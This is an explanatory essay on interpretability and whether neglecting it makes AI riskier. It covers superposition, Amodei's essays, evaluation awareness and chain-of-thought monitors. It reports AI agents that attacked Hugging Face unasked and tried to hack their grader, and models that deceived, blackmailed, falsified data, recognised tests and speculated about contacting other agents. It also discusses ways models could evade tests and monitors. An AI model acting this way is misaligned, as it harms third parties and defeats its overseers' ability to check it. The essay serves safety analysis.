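# Does Neglecting Interpretability Make AI Development Riskier?

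## What it means to understand an AI model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by studying the computation inside it. It mostly studies large language models, which take in text and produce more text, and which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company can build such a model, measure how well it does on tests and sell access to it without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Some researchers think this ignorance makes serious harm more likely as models grow more powerful. Others think other kinds of safety work would do more good. Judging between these views requires some idea of what it means to understand a model.

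### A mechanism that nobody designed

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, its weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random. To train a language model, developers feed it a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and compare those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss, L. Calculus gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

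w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training reward answers that people or other models prefer, but they too work by nudging weights.

Nobody decides how the network should do sums or recognise sarcasm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

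Training can produce strange mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. The survey also mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

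### Activations, features and neurons

The weights stay fixed once training ends. What changes from one input to the next is the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes a particular piece of text. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, every token begins as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activation h after layer ℓ is

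h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms what is already there. The model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Anyone who holds the weights can print out every one of these numbers. The trouble is that they come without labels.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the simplest case the pattern is a direction, and multiplying the activation by the "French" direction entry by entry, then adding up the products, measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require causation as well as correlation, so strengthening or suppressing a feature must change the behaviour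 associated with the concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features as the smallest independent units of a network's representations, whether or not people have a word for them. The choice of definition matters because an investigator who looks only for familiar concepts will miss any units that no human concept matches.

The obvious place to look for features is the single neuron, which here means one entry in the list. Researchers who looked there found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so they can't understand a network just by cataloguing one concept per neuron. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron that fired at pictures of clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The problem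 is widespread. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. GPT-4's limits as an explainer may account for some of that failure, but hardly all of it.

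The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, say French, dogs and cookery, if each has its own arrow in the plane and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. French is (1, 0), dogs is (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery is (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept is read back by multiplying the activation by its arrow, as before, and setting any negative result to zero. A French text about neither dogs nor cookery produces the activation (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. A French text about dogs produces the sum of two arrows, (0.5, 0.87), and French and dogs each read 0.5, half of what they should. This error is called interference. It appears only when concepts occur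 together, so the scheme works best when each concept is rare. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, which would make it hard to interpret on its own.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained to compress and rebuild lists of rare features learn overlapping arrangements of this kind. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers have since extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates that this is orders of magnitude more than the number of dimensions in the model's activations.

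Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains real language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence for it. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis and point out that the extraction methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, which weakens the argument from millions of features. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question either, because they can occur without compression. Two neurons can represent two concepts in perpendicular directions, and if those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a newer concern that standard measures mistake a word with two meanings for two concepts sharing space. Whichever side is right, the single neuron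 is a poor unit of study, and most recent work looks for directions or other patterns across many neurons.

### Interpretability and its neighbours

Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by studying its internal computation, though some surveys also include the study of inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify a model's internal parts and how they work together. Sharkey and colleagues say that we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. By this standard, an explanation must be useful in one of these ways, not just plausible.

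The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" cause a good deal of confusion. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of fifteen practitioners and academics associated "interpretability" with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, but the other five did not. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) defined explainability with a quotation that originally defined interpretability, and acknowledged this in a footnote added after publication.

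Explainability concerns the reasons someone gives to a person affected by a decision. *GFGE* (2026) defines it as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. For example, a borrower who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against her, and in some places the law entitles her to an answer. Transparency means disclosing information such as training methods, data sources or test results. A company can publish all of these without knowing how its model works. A system is reliable if it keeps giving good results in the conditions where people use it, which is also possible without anyone understanding how it works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

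An explanation can meet a formal standard of honesty and still give its recipient a wrong picture of the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose model contains the rule "refuse if income is below 5,000". The model is interpretable to the lender, who can read the rule but wants to keep it from competitors. A 19-year-old with an income of 4,000 applies. Under the scheme Zhong and colleagues propose, the lender may tell him that it refused him because his income is below 5,000 and he is 20 or younger. They count this as faithful because the model does refuse everyone who meets both conditions, and because the lender could have split its rule into two equivalent ones, for younger and older applicants. That reasoning is valid, but the applicant will probably conclude that his age mattered, when it did not.

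Black-box methods of studying a model use only what goes in and what comes out, including any reasoning the model writes along the way. White-box methods read or change the model's internal numbers. Both depend on access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes intermediate levels, such as letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. An advantage of black-box testing is that it works on any system, regardless of design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it also yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

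The kind of access an investigator gets usually depends on who they are. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical white-box investigator as the company that owns the model, and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or a response team called in after an incident. A developer may therefore understand a model quite well while everyone else has to take the developer's word for it. This is why we need a separate term, public interpretability, for the interpretability findings, tools and model access that people outside the developer can inspect and check. A developer can narrow the gap without releasing its own model. Anthropic's researchers, for example, built a tool that turns activations into readable text, and with *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* they released the training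 code and working versions for popular open models. Outsiders can test the method on those models, but they cannot use those versions to check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

### Three hard cases

A developer can publish a model's weights even if nobody understands the model. Publishing them is a form of transparency and gives every researcher with enough computing power white-box access, but someone still has to do interpretability work to find out what the numbers mean. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for open-weight models. Some definitions of openness also require materials such as the training code and descriptions of the data, as *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) notes, but those would mainly document how the model learned.

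A model asked why it recommended one drug over another may write a sensible paragraph about side effects. It generates this explanation token by token, just as it generated the recommendation. Side effects may have played a part in the computation behind the recommendation, but the wording of the explanation doesn't show whether they did. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model can report facts about its own internals that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour, but they list it among the field's unproven assumptions.

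Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that people learn about models by conversing with them. They concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model and that direct inspection may suit safety-critical uses better. This concession is more credible because it goes against their own proposal. They also suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internals, so that they can compare its account with physical evidence. Until someone makes such a comparison, a model's explanation of itself, however fluent, is not an interpretation of the model.

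The last case is a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, which a bank uses to approve loans. The questions are whether the applicant earns more than 5,000 and whether she has a job, and the bank refuses anyone who answers no to either. Anyone can read the tree and predict its decision on every possible applicant, so it passes the test that Sharkey and colleagues set. But if it turns away retired people with large savings who would have repaid, it is fully interpretable and still unreliable. Being able to read the tree helps a loan officer spot the mistake on paper instead of discovering it over years of lost business, but the bank still has to change the tree to fix it.

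### Three levels of understanding

No large language model can be read the way the tree can. When people say that researchers "understand" one, they usually mean a partial understanding, which could come from any of three kinds of work.

The most modest kind of understanding is checking for a property chosen in advance, such as whether the model internally registers a statement as false. The investigator collects examples with and without the property and trains a probe, a small classifier that detects the property from the model's activations. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features, because it shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. To make a stronger claim, the investigator must change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. A probe can be useful to someone who understands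 nothing else about the model, but it won't reveal properties that nobody thought to look for.

To search for unknown problems, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guesses, rather than starting with a concept and looking for the part that matches it. Sharkey and colleagues compare this process to reverse engineering a machine. The search can turn up something nobody expected, but if it finds nothing, researchers can't easily tell whether the model has no problems or the search missed one.

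Explaining the whole model is the most ambitious of the three. Bereska and Gavves describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program. Researchers could hope to use such an explanation to show that a dangerous capability is absent, whereas behavioural tests can only show that one is present. Current methods work on a much smaller scale. Barez and colleagues report that most techniques for tracing the computation inside a language model explain how it produced a single token, while the behaviour that worries people unfolds over thousands of tokens.

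## The claim that neglecting interpretability raises risk

People who say that it is dangerous to build AI without understanding it may mean any of five things:

1. Opacity, the lack of an explanation for what a model does, causes harmful behaviour.
2. Opacity hides harmful behaviour that has other causes.
3. A developer who invests less in interpretability is riskier than an otherwise identical developer who invests more.
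4. Interpretability is necessary for safety.
5. Interpretability must mature before models become very powerful.

A person can accept some of these and not others. For example, someone could agree that opacity hides faults but think better testing would find the same faults, in which case interpretability would be useful but not necessary.

A model's opacity does not itself cause harm. Two copies of a model behave the same way even if one owner can explain it completely and the other cannot explain it at all. If a model deceives people, that is mainly because of how it was trained. It is more plausible that opacity raises risk indirectly, because developers who could see what their training was producing might correct it early and so build fewer harmful models. But this assumes that they could also fix the problems they saw, which is a separate skill.

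The claim about two developers is hard to test because no two real developers are otherwise identical. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered the company's early investment in mechanistic interpretability as an example of its commitment to building AI in the right way. That may be good evidence of the company's attitude, but it doesn't show that the investment makes its models safer. Similarly, households that own fire extinguishers may have fewer fires because careful people buy extinguishers, even though owning one doesn't stop a fire from starting.

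The companies' records don't settle the question either. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he attributes these partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, a mistake a company can make however well it understands its models' internal workings. With so few incidents and so many differences between the companies, nobody can tell what interpretability contributed.

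Even if one developer really is safer than another, it may not be safe enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he calls the standard Anthropic hopes to get its rivals to meet "woefully inadequate".

### A release decision in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what a developer does with its findings. Suppose that 5 per cent of the models a developer trains are harmful, and that its behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are harmful. The tests catch 30 of these and the developer releases the other 20, so 2 per cent of its releases are harmful. (The exact share is very slightly higher, because the developer withholds the 30 models it caught.)

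If the developer adds an interpretability team that examines the models that passed and catches a quarter of the harmful ones, the team finds 5 of the 20. That leaves 15, or 1.5 per cent. If managers overrule the team's warnings, the figure stays at 2 per cent. The developer might also pay for the team by cutting its other tests until they miss 60 per cent of harmful models. Then 30 harmful models pass the tests and the team catches a quarter of them, leaving 22.5 on average. That is 2.25 per cent, higher than the 2 per cent before the developer added the team.

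In general,

harmful share = p × m × (1 − a × c)

where p is the share of models that are harmful, m is the share of those that the ordinary tests miss, c is the share of the misses that interpretability catches, and a is the probability that the developer acts on what it learns. If c is a quarter and the developer always acts, it breaks even when its other tests miss about 53 per cent.

The looser claim that opacity causes harm is about p, since it predicts that developers with more insight would build fewer bad models. The claim that opacity hides harm is about m and c. If two developers are otherwise identical, the one with the higher c has the lower share, provided it sometimes acts on its findings. This comparison is true almost by arithmetic, but it is of little use for judging real developers, who have to take the money for interpretability from something else.

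The example does not support the claim that interpretability is necessary. A developer could also reach 1.5 per cent without it by improving its ordinary tests until they missed only 30 per cent. To support the claim, one would have to show that ordinary tests cannot improve enough. The claim about timing depends on how much damage each harmful release does, which the formula leaves out. If more powerful models did ten times the damage, the harmful share would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent to keep the expected harm the same.

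c depends only on the harmful models that the ordinary tests miss. A tool might detect half of all harmful models and still add nothing, if every model it detected was among the 30 that the ordinary tests had already caught.

Managers who ignore a warning may also have a decent reason. If the tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 harmless models, it produces about 48 false alarms along with its 5 correct warnings. About nine in ten warnings are then wrong, and a company that delayed a launch for each one would soon start ignoring them.

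### Amodei's argument

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* makes the best-known case for interpretability as a safety measure. He calls developers' ignorance of how their models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and attributes many of the risks of AI to it. Some of his reasons for this view are stronger than others.

Amodei first argues that because developers do not understand a model's mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. But prediction does not always require understanding, or follow from it. Developers use scaling laws to forecast a model's general ability from the computing power used to train it, without knowing how that model will work. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these laws have more than a decade of evidence in their favour. Cellular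 automata, which he lists among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, are grids of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Anyone can learn the whole rule, but for some automata nobody knows how to find the pattern after a million steps except by running them.

Explaining a model's mechanism might not be enough to predict its behaviour. Amodei still has a point, because scaling laws forecast average performance, while a developer worried about misalignment needs to know about particular and perhaps rare behaviour, which is much harder to extrapolate.

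Amodei's argument about deception is stronger. A deceptive model has a reason to behave well when someone is checking. He compares testing it from the outside to asking a man whether he is a terrorist: the answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He wants interpretability to provide a separate check. If developers trained a model to look good on the interpretability tool, a good result would no longer mean much, so he advises them to be very hesitant about doing this with models they release. He adds that even consulting the tool too often while adjusting one model's training will gradually make its results less reliable.

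Besides asking a model whether it is honest, testers can put it in a situation where lying would help it and watch what it does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating among the behaviours that people have already seen in AI systems, and he notes that Anthropic found some misaligned behaviour in its own testing. Ordinary tests evidently catch some of it. But he also says that a problem could arise in training and not show up in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Nobody can count the deceptions that every test missed, so we cannot tell from the known cases whether the tests catch nearly all of them or very few.

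Amodei also worries about misuse. People can misuse a model with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks it into giving help its developer wanted it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Developers can discover jailbreaks only by trying prompts, and they can't try every possible one. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Blocking all jailbreaks is an ambitious goal, because it includes those nobody has thought of yet.

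Another, more basic objection is that misuse can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model's aims. A person asks for something dangerous and the model provides it. The developer can intervene without understanding the model, by filtering requests, restricting access or closing accounts. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and a map of a model's concepts might show that it understands how viruses spread, but not whether the person asking is a doctor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He mentions looking inside models only in the next sentence, which is about losing control of them.

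Amodei's argument about missing evidence has become less convincing since he made it in April 2025. He wrote then that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions. Experimenters had got models to lie by training them in somewhat artificial ways, and models sometimes did things that looked vaguely like cheating on a test, but this was far from a general tendency to deceive people to gain power. He attributed the lack of evidence to the models' opacity, since nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both groups. He thought that really compelling evidence might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of it.

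Seventeen months later Amodei did call for a slowdown, but not because of evidence from interpretability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons, AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Their actions were alarming enough without any analysis of their activations. Interpretability might still help settle whether the agents had a general inclination to seek power or were just very single-minded about their score, which the incident leaves open. But the argument wrongly predicted what kind of evidence would persuade people, at least in Amodei's own case.

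If opacity means we would see no evidence of danger whether or not models were dangerous, the lack of evidence is no reason for either reassurance or alarm. Amodei mostly avoids treating it as a reason for alarm, saying instead that opacity makes it hard to know how dangerous the models are.

His last main reason concerns high-stakes uses. He says that banks and operators of safety-critical equipment avoid AI in many applications because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes, and that in mortgage lending the law requires explanations the models cannot provide. This is mostly a complaint about lost benefits. If a hospital refuses to use a model because its mistakes can't be bounded, the model does no harm there. Better interpretability would lead to more use in dangerous settings, which would be an improvement only if the extra confidence was justified. Explanations can also mislead,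 as the lender's did with the 19-year-old loan applicant.

Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest in this part of the argument. Anthropic intends to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that will pay for explanations, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves.

### Which of the claims he makes

Amodei clearly believes that opacity hides harmful behaviour, and he wants interpretability to mature before models become very powerful. He is less precise about causation. He calls the risks "consequences" of opacity, but he also says that a deceptive tendency might come from the training process and that opacity makes the tendency hard to find.

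In his April 2025 essay, he urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability but does not rank developers. He comes closer to comparing them in his November 2026 essay, where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. These factors correspond roughly to p, c and a in the formula above. A developer could be good at looking inside its models but neither willing nor required to hold them back when something looks wrong.

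Readers of Amodei's essay have disagreed most about whether he thinks interpretability is necessary. He writes that to address the risks of misalignment people will have to "see inside AI models much more clearly", which sounds like a claim of necessity. In a footnote he says he does not mean that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. These statements are consistent, because a tool can be necessary without being the only one needed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach can make safeguards highly reliable. He at first took Amodei to be calling interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception, but withdrew that criticism after reading the essay more closely.

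Others reject even the weaker claim that interpretability is one of several requirements for safety. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor as saying that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. Amodei would presumably agree that it is not sufficient, because findings protect people only if someone acts on them. He and Kapoor disagree about whether it is necessary.

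### Medicines, cars and employees

The best argument on Kapoor's side is that people already rely on many things they do not understand. People took aspirin for decades before researchers knew how it worked, and surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still argue about how they produce unconsciousness. Amodei's list of things that people understand only in principle includes economies and the development of the human brain. This kind of ignorance has more precedent than he suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes regulating it much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

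Drug regulators will approve a medicine without knowing its mechanism, but they require extensive testing instead. Amodei, who would like them to move faster, says they assume new drugs often don't work and often have serious safety problems. He says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the process. AI companies release new models every few months.

The difference in time matters less than the difference in what the tests can show. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of patients.) This assumes that the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and that the drug acts the same way inside and outside the trial. The second assumption is safe because a molecule cannot detect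 whether it is in a trial.

A language model may be able to notice that it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, recognised that it was in a test around half the time. Suppose a model faces 3,000 tests, recognises half of them, always behaves well in those, and also passes the rest. If the tests it recognises are a random half, the other 1,500 are still informative. The evidence would be only moderately weaker, with the upper limit on the model's rate of bad behaviour rising from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

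The tests a model recognises may well not be a random half, however. Tests for the most dangerous behaviour can be elaborate and contrived, which might make them the easiest to spot. If the model recognises every test of whether it would copy itself to another computer, its good behaviour in those tests is no evidence of what it would do outside them, however many it passes. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, just as a driver who spots a police car may already have been keeping to the speed limit. But the tester cannot tell whether the model has changed its behaviour.

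Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully reduced their pollution only during the test. The medicines comparison would fail for these cars too, but researchers found the problem without reading the software, by driving the cars on ordinary roads and measuring the exhaust. So even when a product can recognise a test, a better test may be enough to expose it. This was fairly easy with the cars, because their software relied on a few crude signs, such as the position of the steering wheel. A capable language model can use anything in the text it reads, so it is harder to be sure that a test contains no clues.

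Employees are a closer parallel than either drugs or cars. An employer cannot read an applicant's brain, and applicants behave differently in interviews than at work. Employers rely on references, probation, audits and rules that require two signatures on a large payment. These measures work partly because one dishonest employee can usually do only limited damage. The kind of AI that worries Amodei would run as millions of copies of one model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Those copies could all share the same fault, whereas a company's employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time.

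These comparisons show that safety does not always require understanding. They give less reassurance about a very capable model that can recognise tests, because testing, which substitutes for understanding in the other cases, would be less reliable. Evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour would then be more valuable, if interpretability can provide it in time.

### The race with capabilities

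Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would be very likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems they found, and then scan it again. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years on its current course. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, so he described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models.

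Anthropic also set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", three years before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast. This may be a less demanding standard than the MRI, and it is a goal rather than a prediction. It is also difficult to check, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams did, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. But flaws that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

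Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that at most about 3 per cent had been found. He wrote of several recent breakthroughs, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes 2024 and 2025 as a time of confusion, when methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones and different teams mapping the same model got different results. It describes the field as exciting again in 2026, though with a mixture of techniques rather than one that would explain everything.

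Amodei's later remarks are mixed too. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes his January 2026 claim of a great deal of progress. In September, Infobae reports, he wrote that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models. Both statements can be true if the field started from almost nothing, but the second is discouraging so close to 2027.

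Amodei's record as a forecaster is a further reason for care. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalls that Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the figure was about 20 to 40 per cent. Similarly, Anthropic could meet its 2027 interpretability goal on its own models while other developers remain years behind.

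In April 2025, Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require companies to scan their models, because it was not even clear what a law should specify. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had decided that the risks were definite enough for binding rules. He proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and that the government have the power to block a release. None of his proposals there requires interpretability, which suggests that he still did not think the law should mandate scans yet.

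He also changed his mind about slowing down. In 2025 he compared slowing AI development to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He hoped instead that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability right. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow its pace. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought the extra time would help with interpretability, as well as alignment, testing and more careful operations.

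By his own dates, the extra time would probably not be enough for the MRI. In June 2026 he thought "country of geniuses" AI was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September he spoke of gaining an extra year or two, which would move that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Only the very end of the new range reaches the earliest date in his forecast for interpretability.

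Amodei answers that the race is not all or nothing, because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to find a model's problems. This is reasonable, and in the release example any increase in c helps a developer who acts on the findings. But it replaces the claim that interpretability must mature before models become very powerful with the weaker claim that more interpretability would be better. More of most other safety work would also be better, and that work competes with interpretability for money, researchers and time.

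## Why testing behaviour may not be enough

The case for interpretability as a safety measure depends on two claims, that black-box methods leave a gap and that only white-box methods can fill it. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

The gap comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. This is where the comparison with drug trials broke down. Suppose that 5 per cent of models are unsafe, that safe models always pass, and that an unsafe model passes every test it recognises but fails 90 per cent of the time when it takes the test for real life. If r is the chance that an unsafe model recognises the test, then

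chance that an unsafe model passes = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)

When r is 0, only 10 per cent of unsafe models pass, and a model that passes has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe. When r is a half, 55 per cent of unsafe models pass, and the chance rises to 2.8 per cent. When r is 1, the chance is still 5 per cent, so the tester has learned nothing from the result.

Current models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. These figures exclude any recognition that Astra did not write down. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor,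 GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times as high. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model identifies its surroundings as a simulation, it may do things there that it would not do to a real company.

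The argument so far does not show that anyone has to look inside the model, because a tester could instead try to reduce r by making tests harder to recognise.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

One way to do this is deployment simulation, which reuses real work as test material. OpenAI took records of 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn. Another model simulated the tools, such as file searches, and a monitor graded the new model's actions for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

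The method should work because real tasks contain few of the clues that reveal an invented one. OpenAI tested this by showing a model pairs of real and simulated runs and asking which was real. The model wrongly chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Earlier, OpenAI had tried the method on about 1.3 million real conversations. Its forecasts of how often each kind of unwanted behaviour would occur after release were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, though a few were wrong by a factor of about 10. GPT-5.2 classified roughly 5 per cent of both the simulated and the real conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100 per cent for some standard benchmarks.

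In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion might. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and Astra tends to write down less that would incriminate it. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor having less evidence to judge.

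Tests can also miss rare behaviour. The monitor did not flag either model at the highest level of severity, which is for taking part in a broader harmful plan. A rule of thumb from drug trials, dividing 3 by the number of tasks, puts the rate of such cases below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have detected them. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still have about 55 of them daily. Replaying old work also can't show how a model would behave in a situation that no model has been in before.

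Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda suggests another black-box check: questioning many copies of a model while they cannot communicate and looking for inconsistencies, as detectives do with suspects. Honest witnesses can all draw on the same events, but liars have to invent details. If two liars independently pick from ten equally likely details, they will agree only a tenth of the time. Copies of a model, though, share the same weights and may well invent the same detail. Honest copies can also contradict each other, since models usually choose their words partly at random.

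Someone also has to make sure that the copies are separate. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on very similar problems. In 43 per cent of the runs OpenAI sampled, the reasoning included speculation about whether other agents were present and whether the model could contact them.

### Reading the chain of thought

The most useful black-box method is probably to have a second model, called a monitor, read the chain of thought for signs of bad intent. There is good reason to expect this to work, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only so many steps in a row before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to require this, a monitor that reads the chain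 of thought should find it.

OpenAI tested this by having models secretly solve maths problems while doing a programming job. It picked problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told the model to hide the answer in its code. A monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions detected the hidden task every time Astra attempted it. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

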